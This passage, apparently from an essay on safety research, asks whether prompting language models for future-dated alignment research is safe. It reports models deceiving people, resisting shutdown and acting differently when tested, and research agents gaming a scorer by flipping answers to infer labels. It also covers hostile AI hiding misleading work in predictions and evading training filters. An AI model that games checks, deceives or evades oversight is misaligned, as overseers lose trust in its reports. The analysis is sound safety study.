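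There is little evidence about real models. Jose reports that in preliminary tests, GPT-3 seemed to draw on a general idea of how people react to GPT-3's output, without solving for a fixed point. He thinks a stronger model might generate ordinary continuations and keep those that would come true. He considers this fairly safe because those continuations would be close to what is likely anyway. Solving directly for a fixed point would be more dangerous, since the solution could be far from anything likely.

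Future-dated prompts can have this problem because people who read the model's answer can change the future it predicts. Suppose researchers in 2026 circulate the model's version of a 2050 textbook, which is built around method A. Students learn method A, funders pay for work on it, and real textbooks in 2050 are full of it. If the model had written about method B, the real textbooks might have been full of B instead. Both versions would be good predictions, even if only B works. A model that selected for predictability would favour whichever method the field was least likely to abandon, and the field would be very predictable if it stopped checking its results.

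The effect should be weaker than with stock prices, because much else will influence a field over 24 years and nobody will score the model's answer in 2050. The problem arises only if the model has learned to improve its accuracy on documents that will never be part of its training. But the user cannot tell from the textbook whether the model has learned to do this.

### Taking the readers out of the prediction

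The most direct remedy is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. This works better for research than for stock prices, because a correct theorem from that world is just as useful in ours, while a price forecast may be wrong here. Wei Dai's original proposal included this protection by scoring the Oracle only when nobody sees its answer.

With a language model, the protection has to come from the prompt. People would rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a prompt in which they do might make the model assign more probability to something strange having happened, such as an AI takeover. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that researchers commit in advance to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The prompt then indicates that the number came up.

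However, other AI systems in the predicted world might have worked out what the model would have written and shown that to their own users. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI. That condition is hard to meet for a prompt dated 2050, because a 2050 without powerful AI is unlikely.

Asking only about the past avoids causal influence, since nothing the model writes can change what has already happened. But the prompt then can't use a future date, unless the user invents an alternative history, as Jermyn did with two thousand years of research starting in 2000. Even then, the model has evidence that it exists, and it may steer the history towards one that leads to its own creation.

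A predictor that never accounts for the effects of its own predictions would be better still. Hubinger and colleagues call this property consequence-blindness, a term from earlier work on Oracles, and admit it is hard to define precisely. A prediction can affect its own accuracy through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, or through the questions people decide to ask next. Nobody knows how to ensure that training produces a model that ignores all of these effects.

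Other researchers have tried to change the scoring. *Joint Scoring Rules* has predictors compete in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what another loses. Making the world easier to predict helps all of them equally, so it raises no predictor's score. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has the predictor report a set of values instead of one, and a version of the method treats all the self-fulfilling values even-handedly.

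Both ideas are attractive for questions with numerical answers, but it is hard to see how they would work for a textbook. Zero-sum scoring needs an outcome to score against, and the real textbook won't exist until 2050. The set of all textbooks that would come true if people read them would be too large to be useful.

### Predicting what is true

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, shares the aim of capability without agency but rejects text prediction as the way to get it. The team he leads at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, wants to build a system that estimates whether a statement is true, rather than whether somebody would write it, as a language model does.

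The system's developers would first relabel the training data. An ordinary language model learns from the sentence "the Sun revolves around the Earth" that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would instead receive the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. Whether the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes a separate, hidden variable, and the system infers its probability from all the evidence. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them without concluding that the Earth is flat.

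For a statement X about alignment, the two approaches estimate different quantities:

future-dated prompt: P(a 2050 paper states X)

Scientist AI: P(X is true)

A fashionable but mistaken claim might have an 80 percent chance of appearing in a future paper and a 10 percent chance of being true. A user who reads a predicted paper from 2050 gets that year's fashions along with its discoveries. Fornasiere and colleagues would go further and stop public users from asking any questions about how agents would behave. That rule would prohibit future-dated prompts, since they ask what researchers would write.

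In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case for the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training never reward or select a predictor for what happens when people use its predictions, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and even choosing between two versions of a model by how well they did after release.

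They then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. A plan to cause serious harm would need many false safety judgments that all fit together, and very few possible predictors give such a pattern of answers. Their main theorem has the form

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which doesn't limit the probability at all.

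So the argument depends on C being small. Bengio and colleagues expect this because training receives no signal about consequences and so does not directly select for dangerous predictors. But it may select for them indirectly. Lower loss requires a good understanding of how people deceive each other, and one commenter on the 2025 paper suggested that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply that knowledge to itself. Hubinger and colleagues similarly worry that training could repurpose a model's ability to predict long-term planners. If the skills that reduce loss also make a predictor dangerous, C could be large even though nobody rewarded harm. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental connections in their mathematics, but nobody has measured them in a trained system.

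The same commenter thought the system might be able to choose between several theories that fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and that nobody could tell whether a superintelligent system was doing so. An ideal Scientist AI would average over such theories instead of choosing among them, weighting each by the evidence and its starting assumptions. The commenter's point still applies to a real system, which will only approximate the ideal.

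The design handles self-fulfilling predictions by not letting the predictor choose which prediction to announce. The predictor only answers questions like "if you announced a 30 percent chance of a fall, how likely would a fall be?" Separate code, which people can inspect, then selects the announcement. This is an improvement on a language model that might make the selection out of sight, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

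The safety argument has other limits. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling must achieve but don't give an algorithm for doing so. Their argument also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse. They don't start from a pretrained language model, so the argument doesn't apply to the base models that people can prompt today.

Scientist AI estimates probabilities, so it also needs somebody to propose a new alignment method before it can assess one. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a version in which a separate generator does this. They don't hold the generator to the same standard of neutrality because the estimator checks its output. In tests on recent papers, language models have been much better at choosing between ideas than at coming up with them. LawZero's guarantee therefore covers assessing ideas but not the harder task of proposing them, which is left to a component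 that may have goals.

### Are post-trained models still predictors?

Almost everything Jose and Janus say about predictors concerns base models, but today's leading models are post-trained. Hubinger and colleagues call the optimistic view of post-training the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, post-training works like a very long prompt, so the model is still a predictor but now predicts only the kind of text that earns a high reward.

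Some mathematics supports this. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the base model during reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that, with this penalty, the best possible model has the probabilities

P_new(text) ∝ P_base(text) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as updating on evidence. Suppose the base model gives a careful answer 1 percent of the time and a careless one 99 percent of the time, and the careful answer earns a reward of 3 while the careless one earns 0. With β at 1, the probability of the careful answer rises to 17 percent. With β at 0.5 it rises to 80 percent, and without any penalty it approaches 100 percent.

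The formula describes the model's outputs but not how the model produces them, so an agent that chose its words to earn reward could match the same probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training might turn a predictor into such an agent. Training might start with a model that predicts a helpful character and remove everything except the character's decision-making. Or it might produce an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself what earns reward, if such an agent takes less information to store than a detailed description of the character. They suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training so that the model keeps its ability to predict everything besides the character.

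Even if the hypothesis holds, developers don't know which character they have selected, because "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" may earn the same reward. Either character also fits poorly with a future-dated prompt, which is supposed to have a human author.

Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero are less willing to count post-trained models as mere predictors. They say that a language model trained on the distribution of human text has no goals as a predictor, but that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily give it goals. Their test is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By that test, even a classifier has a preference if its developers give one class double weight, and a model trained on rewards clearly has one.

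Bengio and colleagues also cite a growing number of experiments in which current models deceived people, acted to preserve themselves, resisted shutdown or changed their behaviour when they detected a test. These results are good evidence against treating the models as harmless, but weaker evidence about whether they are still predictors, because many stories about AI feature machines that resist shutdown, and a model predicting such a character would resist too. A better test would be to vary which author the model is asked to predict. The goals in a predictor's output should change with the author, as the style does, whereas an agent's goals should persist whichever author the prompt names.

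This uncertainty is a problem for future-dated prompting because post-training also seems to supply much of the research ability. When Wen, Ma and Liang measured how much help models needed to reach the ideas in recent papers, further training of the same base model cut the help needed almost in half. A user who stays with a base model can argue more strongly that the model lacks agency, but probably gets worse research.

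Developers could try to make up the difference by training a larger base model, but a participant in the 2025 discussion saw a problem with this. Training that rewards outcomes probably produces more agency for a given amount of computation, but it may also produce more ability. If a pure predictor needs far more computation to do research equally well, the extra computation could bring back some of the agency. The participant suspected that the net effect depends on which ability people need, and left open whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

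## Can the output be new and still safe to read?

Even if developers managed to train an honest predictor with no goals of its own, and it treated the date in the heading as real, its output would depend on who it predicted would be publishing that year. If the most likely author of an alignment paper in 2050 is a hostile AI system, the predictor will write what that system would publish.

### A post from 2050

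johnswentworth worked through this problem in 2022, using the example of his own post from 2050. He began with the attraction of the idea, which is that predicted researchers should do no worse than the real ones and might work faster than real time. The trouble lies in how far the model extrapolates. If it extrapolates too little, the post repeats present ideas. If it extrapolates well, it also forms a view of what the world will be like in 2050. Should AI systems be on course to take over before then, a good enough model will work that out. It will then return what a vastly superhuman AI would write while posing as johnswentworth, and such an AI would presumably write whatever helps to bring its takeover about.

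A useful model therefore has to extrapolate far enough but not too far. He pointed out that nobody knows how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful. He did think near dates were much safer than distant ones.

Whether the output is safe to read depends on the model's estimate of the chance of AI takeover, not the user's. A model that can write useful research from 2050 can probably also predict fairly confidently whether AI will have taken over by then. A user who puts the chance at 10 percent could be prompting a model that assigns it 95 percent, and couldn't tell this from the well-written post it produces.

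### Counting in bits

johnswentworth measured the difficulty in bits of selection, or "optimization pressure":

bits needed = −log₂ P(good outcome)

If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, a good outcome takes 5 bits, because halving the possibilities five times leaves one in 32. A chance of one in a million takes about 20 bits. He argued that predicted research can safely supply only a small number of bits, though he didn't put a figure on it. The method could therefore make the difference only if people were already fairly close to success.

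He thought 20 bits would be too many even for a user who could rule out an AI takeover directly. If the model assigns survival such a low probability, most of the futures without a takeover are bizarre. An asteroid might have hit, a nuclear war might have killed everyone, or aliens might have stopped the AI. Almost none of these futures contains researchers working in peace for thirty years, so the user would have to describe the world they want in great detail.

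He thinks a prompt can't do that, because prompting selects among documents that could turn up in our world, and getting documents from a different world requires changing the model's internals. A model can learn how forum posts change over time, because its training data covers many years. But all the data comes from one world, so if AI will take over in that world, the model has no examples of how people write in a world where it won't. His conclusion seems too strong, since a model that can extrapolate to 2050 at all is already describing a world it has no examples of, and it may well give some probability to a 2050 without a takeover. He is right, though, that the user can't verify which world the model is predicting text from. He hoped that interpretability tools, which let researchers examine and alter a model's internals, would eventually allow them to set that world directly.

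### Who writes the best work?

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that as AI improves, a request for excellent work increasingly becomes a request for an AI's work. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 must have been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer. A future-dated prompt makes this problem worse because it asks for excellent work from a year when AI will probably be better than it is now.

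They saw a small sign of the problem in GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 wrote a bland essay about jobs and misuse, then attributed it to an AI writer. When they asked for the author at the start of the essay instead, it named Sophia. The essay's prose may have changed the model's guess about the author, although post-training could also have inclined it to describe itself as an AI.

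AI systems have since overtaken humans in mathematics, as they had in chess. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at solving open problems. In October, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these include full solutions to 63 percent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent, each using about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. In 2022, anyone who found an unsigned proof of a famous conjecture would have assumed that a mathematician wrote it, but an AI system is now the better guess.

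AI now helps write most papers, at least in the fields that researchers have measured. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked words that language models overuse, such as "delves", in 1.2 million open-access papers. They estimate that authors used a language model in 19 percent of papers in 2023, 52 percent in 2024 and 89 percent in December 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives estimates of 20 percent for 2024, 54 percent for 2025 and 87 percent for the first half of 2026.

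These percentages count a paper even if its authors only had a model correct the grammar of one section. The share of papers that AI wrote outright is much smaller. In the physics papers collected for *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), the detector Pangram labelled about 1 percent as AI-generated in 2023 and 10 percent in 2025. Scientists also supply many of the ideas still. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists developing a specific research question typically brought it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it, though they often asked it to suggest directions when they were still exploring.

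A human name in the heading is therefore weaker evidence of a human author than it once was. Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that only 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model. Holzwarth and colleagues studied different papers, but the gap between the two results is large enough to suggest that most use goes unmentioned.

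The same figures undermine one remedy that Hubinger and colleagues considered, removing all AI-written text from the training data. They hoped the model would learn that its data never contains AI text, and would therefore keep predicting human authors even for years when AI is widespread. They noted that this fails if any AI text slips through. To be safe today, a developer would have to discard most biomedical papers from recent years or stop collecting text in about 2022, which would leave an even longer gap between the training data and 2050. A hostile AI could also get around the filter by persuading people to write the text for it.

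However, an AI author isn't necessarily hostile, and developments since 2023 are partly reassuring. Suppose a heading promises a brilliant result, which the model would once have attributed either to a human breakthrough, at 1 in 10,000, or to a hidden hostile AI, at 1 in 1,000. The hostile AI then gets 91 percent of the probability. If the model can also attribute the result to researchers using an ordinary AI system, at 1 in 10, the hostile AI's share drops to about 1 percent.

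That is reassuring only if the ordinary systems are trustworthy. If one in five of them slants its research in ways its developers haven't noticed, the chance of a bad author goes back up to about 21 percent. The user would be relying on the AI systems of 2050 to be aligned in order to find out how to align AI systems.

### Safe where it is least needed

Hubinger and colleagues explain that a hostile AI could easily exploit a predictor by publishing alignment work that misleads anyone whose model shows it to them early. The training data needn't contain any examples of such work, because the model only has to predict that an AI might do this. The predictor doesn't need to be superintelligent either. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should take that person's advice, and hundreds of such people could be a serious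 danger.

They conclude that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". Predicted documents are safe to read if hostile AI is unlikely in the future, but then people would probably have been fine without them. If hostile AI is likely, people need the help, but the documents are dangerous. On this reasoning, the method does not reduce the overall risk unless users can separate the documents they ask for from the danger they want to avoid.

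The date offers one way to do this, because a document is exposed only to what happens before its publication. Let the chance of an AI takeover be 3 percent by 2031 and 60 percent by 2050, and treat reading a hostile AI's work as fatal, which is how Hubinger and colleagues treat it for most of their analysis. A user who reads a paper from 2050 then runs a 60 percent risk. Even if the genuine papers from that year removed all other danger, the user would be no better off than by doing nothing. A paper from 2031 carries a 3 percent risk. If it lowers the remaining risk from 60 to 50 percent, the total is

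0.03 + 0.97 × 0.50 ≈ 51.5%

which is a real improvement, but a modest one.

The user can also ask about a world that nobody would want to live in. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, or even an all-out nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Such a setback could give researchers a long time to work without anyone building a dangerous AI. Their research would still be useful in our world, even if theirs was beyond saving by then.

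### How unlikely a request can be

Such requests have a limit, which Hubinger and colleagues trace to the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists. The model can't rule this out, if only because it doesn't know what every laboratory is doing. A superintelligence that knew what users would ask for could fake whatever evidence the prompt contains. Writing b for the probability that one exists and c for the probability that the evidence would appear without it,

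P(hostile AI | prompt) ≈ b / (b + c)

when both are small. With b at 1 in 1,000, a prompt describing something that has a 1-in-32 chance of happening by itself gives a hostile AI about 3 percent. At 1 in 1,000 the figure is 50 percent, and at one in a million it is 99.9 percent. In johnswentworth's units, this user can afford 5 bits but not 20.

A near date alone therefore isn't enough to make the output safe. A complete solution to alignment dated next year leaves little time for a takeover, but it is so improbable that a hostile AI becomes a leading explanation for it. The user also doesn't know what values the model assigns to b and c. A model with a good understanding of international politics might assign nuclear war a much lower probability than the user does, which would make the request more dangerous than the user expected.

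Jermyn, the reader who used a summer's weather to show johnswentworth that an unlikely world need not require much of the model, also gave a more useful version of the example. In it, the listed weather keeps certain voters at home in key districts, so politicians who favour very strict AI regulation win. Each day's weather is ordinary, but the sequence leads to a world where hostile AI is less likely.

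The formula helps show when this could work, because it assumes that a hostile AI would produce exactly the evidence in the prompt. That is plausible for a brilliant alignment paper, but not for an arbitrary list of rainy days, which is about equally improbable with or without such an AI. The total number of bits matters less than how much better a hostile AI explains them. Jermyn himself noted that the model might treat such convenient rain as evidence that someone was controlling the weather. Another reader compared this to finding ten coins on a table, all showing heads. That would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries, but a visitor would assume that somebody had arranged them. The user would also need to know which weather produces which election result, which nobody knows.

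### A story about a superintelligence

Some researchers think this danger is exaggerated. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained to imitate humans would very likely not take over the world, because no human has ever done so and an accurate imitation wouldn't either. In their example, a model's text has turned into a story about a superintelligent AI. The model is imitating a human author who doesn't know how to take over the world, so the character may conquer its fictional world in a few vague paragraphs, but the text won't contain a plan that works in the real one. They add that this would hold even if someone connected the character's actions to the internet.

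The argument is convincing for a model that treats a future date as fiction and writes what a person today imagines an AI would publish in 2050. This makes the text harmless, but it also means the text contains nothing new, because the model extrapolates too little. The model that worries johnswentworth predicts what would really appear in 2050, when the authors may not be human. Cohen and Hutter assume that humans generated the training data, which is already doubtful for recent scientific papers.

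Their point about ability does apply here. A predictor can't write a text more cunning than it can work out, whichever author it is imitating, so a model at the level of a good researcher would not produce an irresistible argument. It could still produce a training method with a hidden flaw, since a good researcher could too.

### Five years at a time

johnswentworth did not conclude that people should never use the method. He called it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", and considered an emergency in which models reach human level next month and nobody can delay their release. Whoever is sitting at the prompt should then ask for future alignment research. They should start with a date not far ahead and read the results before going any further, because these may contain warnings or a better plan. He didn't expect it to work, but he knew of nothing better to do at that point.

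Jermyn had a more detailed plan for limited use. Unlike his prompt with two thousand years of research, the plan assumes that the model can predict only futures consistent with its training data, so every condition must concern something that happens after the data ends. He proposed three kinds of request.

The simplest approach is to prompt for the Alignment Forum as it will be in five years. This doesn't require conditioning on anything unlikely, and a user who thinks five years makes a hostile author too likely can choose a shorter period. The user can direct the research by conditioning on researchers having spent more of their time on the questions that seem most important. A mild change like this is unlikely to lead the model to infer a hidden AI. The user can also ask for a post in which researchers look back on the five years and explain what they wish they had done instead.

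Jermyn thought that last request especially valuable because it might reveal the pitfalls of a research programme before anyone has spent years on it. It also asks for less than a solution does. Hubinger and colleagues argue similarly about asking a model how to prompt it safely. They say people are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment outright, so a human author remains more plausible. One possible answer is that the predicted researchers found no safe way to prompt the model, which would be disappointing but worth knowing early.

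When Jermyn wrote this, five years ahead meant 2027. The same request now means 2031, and a forum post from 2031 will very probably have been written with some AI help. A short horizon still limits the time for a takeover, but it no longer makes it likely that a human wrote the post unaided.

The plan suits a problem that divides into many separate parts, because the user can run a prompt for each, but the risk still adds up across runs. Hubinger and colleagues calculate that if each run has an independent probability p of predicting a hostile AI, the user should expect one after about 1/p runs. At 1 percent per run, a hundred runs give a 63 percent chance of at least one hostile text. The total risk is lower if the runs are correlated. If the model's predictions already reflect whether hostile AI is coming, either all the texts are affected or none are, and further runs add no risk.

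### Feeding the results back in

The plan works much less well if alignment needs a long series of steps, each building on the last. A user could ask for fifty years of research instead of five, but that would again require distant dates. Jermyn considered having the user obtain five years of research, put it in a new prompt as if it existed today, and ask for five more years. Ten rounds would yield fifty years of progress without any heading dated more than five years ahead.

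He rejected this because research doesn't suddenly appear. Five years of alignment results by 2031 would be unsurprising, but five years of results by tomorrow morning would be wildly improbable, and a powerful AI would be the most natural explanation. If the chance of this happening without such an AI is one in a million, the earlier formula with b at 1 in 1,000 puts the probability of a hostile AI at 99.9 percent. Each round also makes the prompt stranger. Hubinger and colleagues expect that the model would eventually attribute the research, correctly, to a predictor like itself. This doesn't reassure them, because the model may not treat such a predictor as aligned.

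The user can still use one answer to choose the next question. If a predicted paper from 2031 reports that an approach failed, the user can ask for a 2031 paper about a different approach without mentioning the first. But the author of the second paper knows only what people would know in 2031, so each result draws on at most five years of future work, however many prompts the user writes.

People could also check the predicted results, publish them, and let the field absorb them. The research would then exist, and people could mention it honestly in a later prompt. This restores some serial progress, but only as fast as people can read and verify the results. The field's suspiciously fast progress would also be some evidence to a later model that a powerful AI was involved.

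Jermyn also suggested conditioning on events that would delay AI progress in the predicted world. The user might first condition on the United States banning the export of AI chip designs. Most of these chips are designed in America and made abroad, so a ban would set production back by a few years and make a longer horizon safer. Within that longer period, the user could condition on larger changes, such as the rise of a religion that finds dignity only in the products of human work. If the prompt instead started with a string of odd cultural shifts that all happened to discourage AI, the model would probably assign a higher probability to an AI manipulating society. Jermyn advised starting with mild conditions and moving forward perhaps a month at a time.

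### Repeating the same week

In a reply to johnswentworth, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described a predicted researcher who relives the same short period, say a week, and carries over only written notes. Thousands of weeks of research could accumulate while the date in the prediction stays within the present week or advances only as real time passes.

The model then has to account only for the chance that a hostile AI takes over during that one week. Kosoy granted that this could happen but called it a milder problem, and thought a model with enough information about the world might predict confidently that it won't. Repeating the same week also keeps the total risk from growing. If the chance of a takeover were 1 in 10,000 in each of a thousand separate weeks, the total would be about 10 percent. If every round covers the same week, and the model has enough information to determine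 how that week turns out, all the rounds share a single risk and the total stays near 1 in 10,000.

The notes are the weak point. A researcher who finds a thousand weeks of unfamiliar work on their desk one Monday is in much the same position as a model that finds five years of research in its prompt. If the researcher knows about the scheme, the notes have an innocent explanation, but that explanation is that an AI wrote them. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this family of methods for that reason, especially when developers also train the model on the results, though they think some versions might be made to work. If one round goes wrong, the notes from that round will also be in the model's prompt in every later round.

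The scheme also needs more than a prompt, because Kosoy wanted the model to consult the real researcher, and a base model continuing a title page can't do that. The researcher can never run an experiment that takes longer than a week, and has to spend more of each week reading as the notes grow. A good summary would save time, but whoever wrote it would have to judge which of the earlier results were right.

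## Could the output be checked, and is this better than asking for the research directly?

Every careful way of using predicted research requires someone to decide which results to believe. Supporters think people can do this because checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it. The commenter who suggested the 2067 textbook thought that even an imperfect review of many generated versions would make the books extremely useful. Jermyn would sample several versions of his textbook from slightly different histories, compare them, and check the proofs with programs that people had built in the real world.

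Real-world checking matters because a model can still write a proof that doesn't work, despite the century of verification described in Jermyn's prompt.

### What the checks can catch

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and checks whether each line follows from the axioms and the lines before it. A sound checker rejects an invalid proof even if a hostile superintelligence wrote it, so formal mathematics is the safest thing to request from a predictor.

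Most claims about alignment have no formal statement, though. To prove that a training method makes AI systems honest, a researcher first needs a mathematical definition of honesty. Suppose a predicted textbook defines a system as honest if its answers agree with a detector that reads its internal states, and proves that a certain method always produces such systems. The theorem could be true, and a proof checker could accept it, even if a system learned to fool the detector and lie. A person would have to examine the definition to find this flaw.

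Reviewers would therefore have to judge most of the book themselves, and generating many versions makes their job harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version in 100 contains a method that works. The reviewers accept a working method 90 percent of the time and miss the flaw in 5 percent of the others. Then

P(works | accepted) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

To raise this to 90 percent, the team could miss the flaw in only about one bad book in 1,000. So even if checking is much easier than inventing, it can still be too hard. The bad books that pass the check will also be the ones whose flaws this team is worst at noticing.

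Comparing the versions helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose each version is right about some question 70 percent of the time. With independent errors, the majority of 15 versions is right about 95 percent of the time. If every error comes from one misconception in the model, all 15 versions agree, and the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single version. Jermyn's slightly different histories would vary the authors and their circumstances, but the same model would fill in all of them.

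### A textbook with no authors

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. He gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader can try to follow its claims, or can look at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how their peers reviewed it, and most people do some of both.

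A future-dated textbook gives false evidence about how it was produced. The professors on the title page didn't write it, and nobody reviewed it. A language model wrote it by continuing a heading, and the reader has to decide how far to trust that process.

Even the book's internal consistency is weaker evidence than it would be in a human's work. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and coherent, and an ordinary person would struggle to invent one like it. The detective would learn much less from the same alibi if the suspect were a superintelligence. This also applies to language models that aren't superintelligent, since their training most directly rewards writing detailed and coherent text.

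Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a clear metric improved. They judge what he calls normal science by experiments and mathematics, and have a good record of reaching agreement. They can judge conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record there is much weaker. He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research and much less so about automating conceptual research.

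On this classification, a predicted paper about an experiment isn't normal science yet, because until somebody runs the experiment, a reader can only think and argue about whether the result is plausible. Running it would show whether the prediction was right, but would also mean doing most of the study. Much of what people hope to find in a textbook from 2067 is conceptual anyway, such as a better account of what it means for an AI system to be aligned. The *TASTE* comparisons found that experienced researchers already disagree about which present-day safety proposals are good.

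The user can try to evaluate the predictor instead. Carlsmith suggests training an AI system to imitate a trusted researcher and finding out whether it still behaves like that researcher on work that nobody can check directly. He considers it a very open question whether this would work, but thinks experiments could address it. For example, if a system does well on physics problems of difficulty 1 and then of difficulty 2, this is some evidence about how it will do at difficulty 3. People could test a predictor similarly, by comparing its predicted papers with real ones from one, two and three years after its training cutoff. If it did well in all three years, they would have a reason to trust what it writes under a heading dated a year or two later, but not much reason to trust what it writes under one dated 2050.

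### Seven red lines

johnswentworth, who had worked through the problem of asking for his own post from 2050, thinks the weakest part of any such scheme is the person using it. His 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts from a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this. The client doesn't understand the explanation and concludes that it is possible in principle.

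In johnswentworth's view, people who delegate alignment research to an AI would be like the client of an expert. They don't know what they need, which questions make sense, or what a wrong answer looks like. The AI may give them something that only looks right, or they and the AI may wrongly believe they understand each other. Making the AI a better expert does little to prevent these problems.

One of his examples applies especially well to a predictor. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposed plan. The model predicts the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet, and that text is reassuring. A colleague examines the model's internals and confirms that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the answer was not based on whether the plan would work. A future-dated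 textbook could mislead its readers in the same way, even if the model that wrote it had no aims.

He applies the argument to prompting too. Choosing whom a model should simulate is like hiring, and people who can't tell a good researcher from a confident bad one will hire badly and won't find out. In all his examples the client doesn't notice the failure, so the usual remedy of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it isn't available.

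A commenter replied that if people can't check alignment research done by an AI, they can't check it when humans do it either, so humans couldn't solve the problem at all. Carlsmith's partial answer is that people evaluating a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do good research, but have less reason to think this about an AI. johnswentworth answers that human expertise can grow. He advises anyone who hopes to delegate the hard parts of alignment to study those parts first, and expects even incomplete knowledge to help.

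A later reviewer of the essay defended the principle that validation is easier than generation, arguing that if it were mostly false, open debate wouldn't work at all, and someone who had solved alignment could persuade no more people than someone who hadn't. The reviewer thought a cautious group could get some value from an AI's research by moving one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal, but that a reckless company might just ask its AI for a plan and follow it.

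The reviewer and johnswentworth disagree less than they seem to, because both expect the output's value to depend on how much its readers already know. The principle is safest when the output goes only a little beyond what reviewers understand. This is a problem for future-dated prompts, because using a distant date means requesting work that present-day researchers are badly placed to judge.

### What AI systems have done when asked

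When the textbook prompt appeared in 2021, asking a language model to solve a research problem was not a serious alternative, because GPT-3 could hardly follow instructions. Companies now give the problem to a post-trained model, or a team of such models working as agents, which can search the literature, write code, run experiments and try again.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), describe nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model has to learn a task from the error-prone labels of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

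share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is what the strong student scores when it learns from correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The discovered methods worked less well in other settings. The best one carried over to mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked for mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some flipped their answer to a single question, submitted again, and inferred the correct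 label from the change in score.

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures of AI systems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. Depending on the failure, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a small model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception the agents averaged 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for six experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but, unlike the agents, couldn't test and revise their methods. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

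Anthropic then gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The method needed only about 2,000 training examples.

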